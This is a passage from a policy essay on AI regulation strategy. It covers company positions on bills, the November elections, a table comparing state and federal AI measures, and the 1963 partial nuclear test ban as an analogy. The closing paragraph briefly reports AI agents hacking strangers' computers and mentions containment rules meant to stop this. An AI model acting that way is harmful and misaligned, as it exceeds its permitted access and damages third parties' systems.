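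But Anthropic has most firmly supported laws that resemble what it already does. It asked for a weaker SB 1047, complained about the stronger version of the RAISE Act, and wrote the October draft. As a test, Bullock proposed turning Amodei's outline into a bill and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the text. Altman's change of mind on licensing is a good reason to insist that every company take a public position on actual bill text.

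### The November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed about 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and industry-funded ones did poorly.

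Several advocates of regulation will sit in Congress. Wiener won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, which is more than SB 53 requires. William Lawrence of Michigan, who also won, campaigned against a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development. More than two dozen House members of both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

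Trump can veto any bill the new Democratic majorities pass. To override a veto with every seat filled and every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. He calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, so a ban or a licensing law is very unlikely to take effect before 2029 unless he changes his mind or public pressure becomes overwhelming. Trahan's bill has a better chance, but losing Obernolte would make those Republican votes harder to get. The chip-tracking and export bills in the defence package are closest to passing, and their Republican supporters mostly care about China.

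The states could act sooner than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. If Congress stays deadlocked, a group that wants licensing might find it easier to persuade one of these governors than 11 Republican senators.

### Whether SB 1047 helped SB 53

California passed a modest law, SB 53, a year after a stronger bill, SB 1047, failed. Advocates of modest requests can say that State Senator Scott Wiener succeeded once he asked for less, while advocates of strong ones can say that the campaign for SB 1047 built a coalition, led to the expert report and made SB 53 look reasonable. The California case is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough to show which is right.

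Other cases narrow the possibilities a little. The table shows, for each of six measures, whether someone had already asked the same government for a stronger one.

| Measure | Main request | Stronger request first? | Governor or president | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports on large runs | Yes, the Senate licensing framework | Biden for, Trump against | In force 15 months, then revoked |
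| SB 1047 | Safety duties and liability | No | Governor against | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Disclosure | Yes, SB 1047 | Governor for | Law |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | Disclosure and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Governor wanted it weaker | Weaker version became law |
| Utah's HB 286 | Disclosure | No | White House against | Died in the state Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and licences | No | Trump against | In committee |

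Utah is the most useful comparison because Fiefia proposed nearly the same thing there as Wiener, and his bill failed. A modest request is therefore not enough. Nobody had proposed a stronger bill in Utah, which fits the theory that a large demand has to come first. But New York also passed a disclosure law, and no stronger bill had failed there. Its sponsors started with a tougher text and let the governor weaken it, which may have much the same effect as an earlier, stronger bill failing.

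In every row, the result matches the position of the governor or president, whatever the size of the request. This is partly because governors can veto bills and partly because they respond to the same lobbying as everyone else. Still, it suggests that advocates should find out early what the governor or president would sign. Green-Lowe similarly had the impression that Republican congressional staff in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the White House's position.

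If SB 1047 did help, it probably wasn't through the door-in-the-face effect, which requires the second request to come soon after the first. Wiener added the main disclosure duties to SB 53 in July 2025, more than nine months after the veto. The expert report and an experienced coalition are more plausible explanations. A group can get both without proposing a bill that fails, although a governor has less reason to commission a report when the legislature hasn't sent him a controversial bill.

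Much else changed between the two bills. Models had improved, Anthropic had moved from lukewarm support to endorsement, and Congress had just refused to override state AI laws. Separating the causes is even harder in 2026, when a major incident, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown, the ban bill and an election all came within four months. Crediting any one of these for the stronger FRONTIER Act is largely guesswork.

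### The nuclear test ban

The older campaign against nuclear tests shows what can happen in the decades after activists win part of what they want. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, and later Women Strike for Peace campaigned to end the tests. Many supporters were parents who feared that fallout was contaminating their children's milk.

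The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a complete ban, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the others followed. The main obstacle was verification, because each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a partial treaty that August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

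The treaty largely solved the problem of fallout. None of the three countries tested above ground again, although France and China, which did not sign, continued until 1974 and 1980. The treaty did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests underground after 1963, partly because President Kennedy had promised the military an extensive underground programme in return for its support. Accepting preemption to get an AI law passed could be a similar concession if it strengthened the companies' position on the next law.

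People who think the partial treaty led to stronger agreements point out that it committed its parties to seek an end to all tests, a promise recalled in the preamble of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They also cite the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a cap on size much like a training cap. They argue that rivals had learned they could make nuclear agreements and keep them. But the 1974 limit did not formally take effect until 1990, after long disputes over verification. A complete ban opened for signature only in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force.

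The opposing view is that the treaty reduced the pressure to go further. In a 1984 article, the historian Paul Boyer described how quickly Americans' worry about nuclear war faded. In 1959, 64% named it as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1964 only 16% did. Boyer thought the treaty had created an illusion of safety, since the tests continued out of sight. He also gave other causes, including the Vietnam War, which drew many activists' attention away. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also passed, so people might have relaxed even without a treaty.

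Nobody knows whether campaigners could have won a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 by refusing the partial one. The negotiators were only four inspections a year apart, but a complete ban would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, without the underground testing programme that had won over the military. Fallout would have continued while campaigners held out for a complete ban.

Both sides' accounts can be partly right, because the treaty affected governments and the public differently. It gave diplomats experience and a commitment to build on, but it also ended the visible harm that had made voters care. Some AI laws could have the same mixed effect. Subramanyam's containment rules, if they worked, would stop AI agents from hacking strangers' computers. That is well worth doing, but it would also remove the incidents that have most alarmed Congress, while companies went on building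 more capable models. Incident reporting would increase public attention if the reports were published, but California keeps most of its reports confidential.
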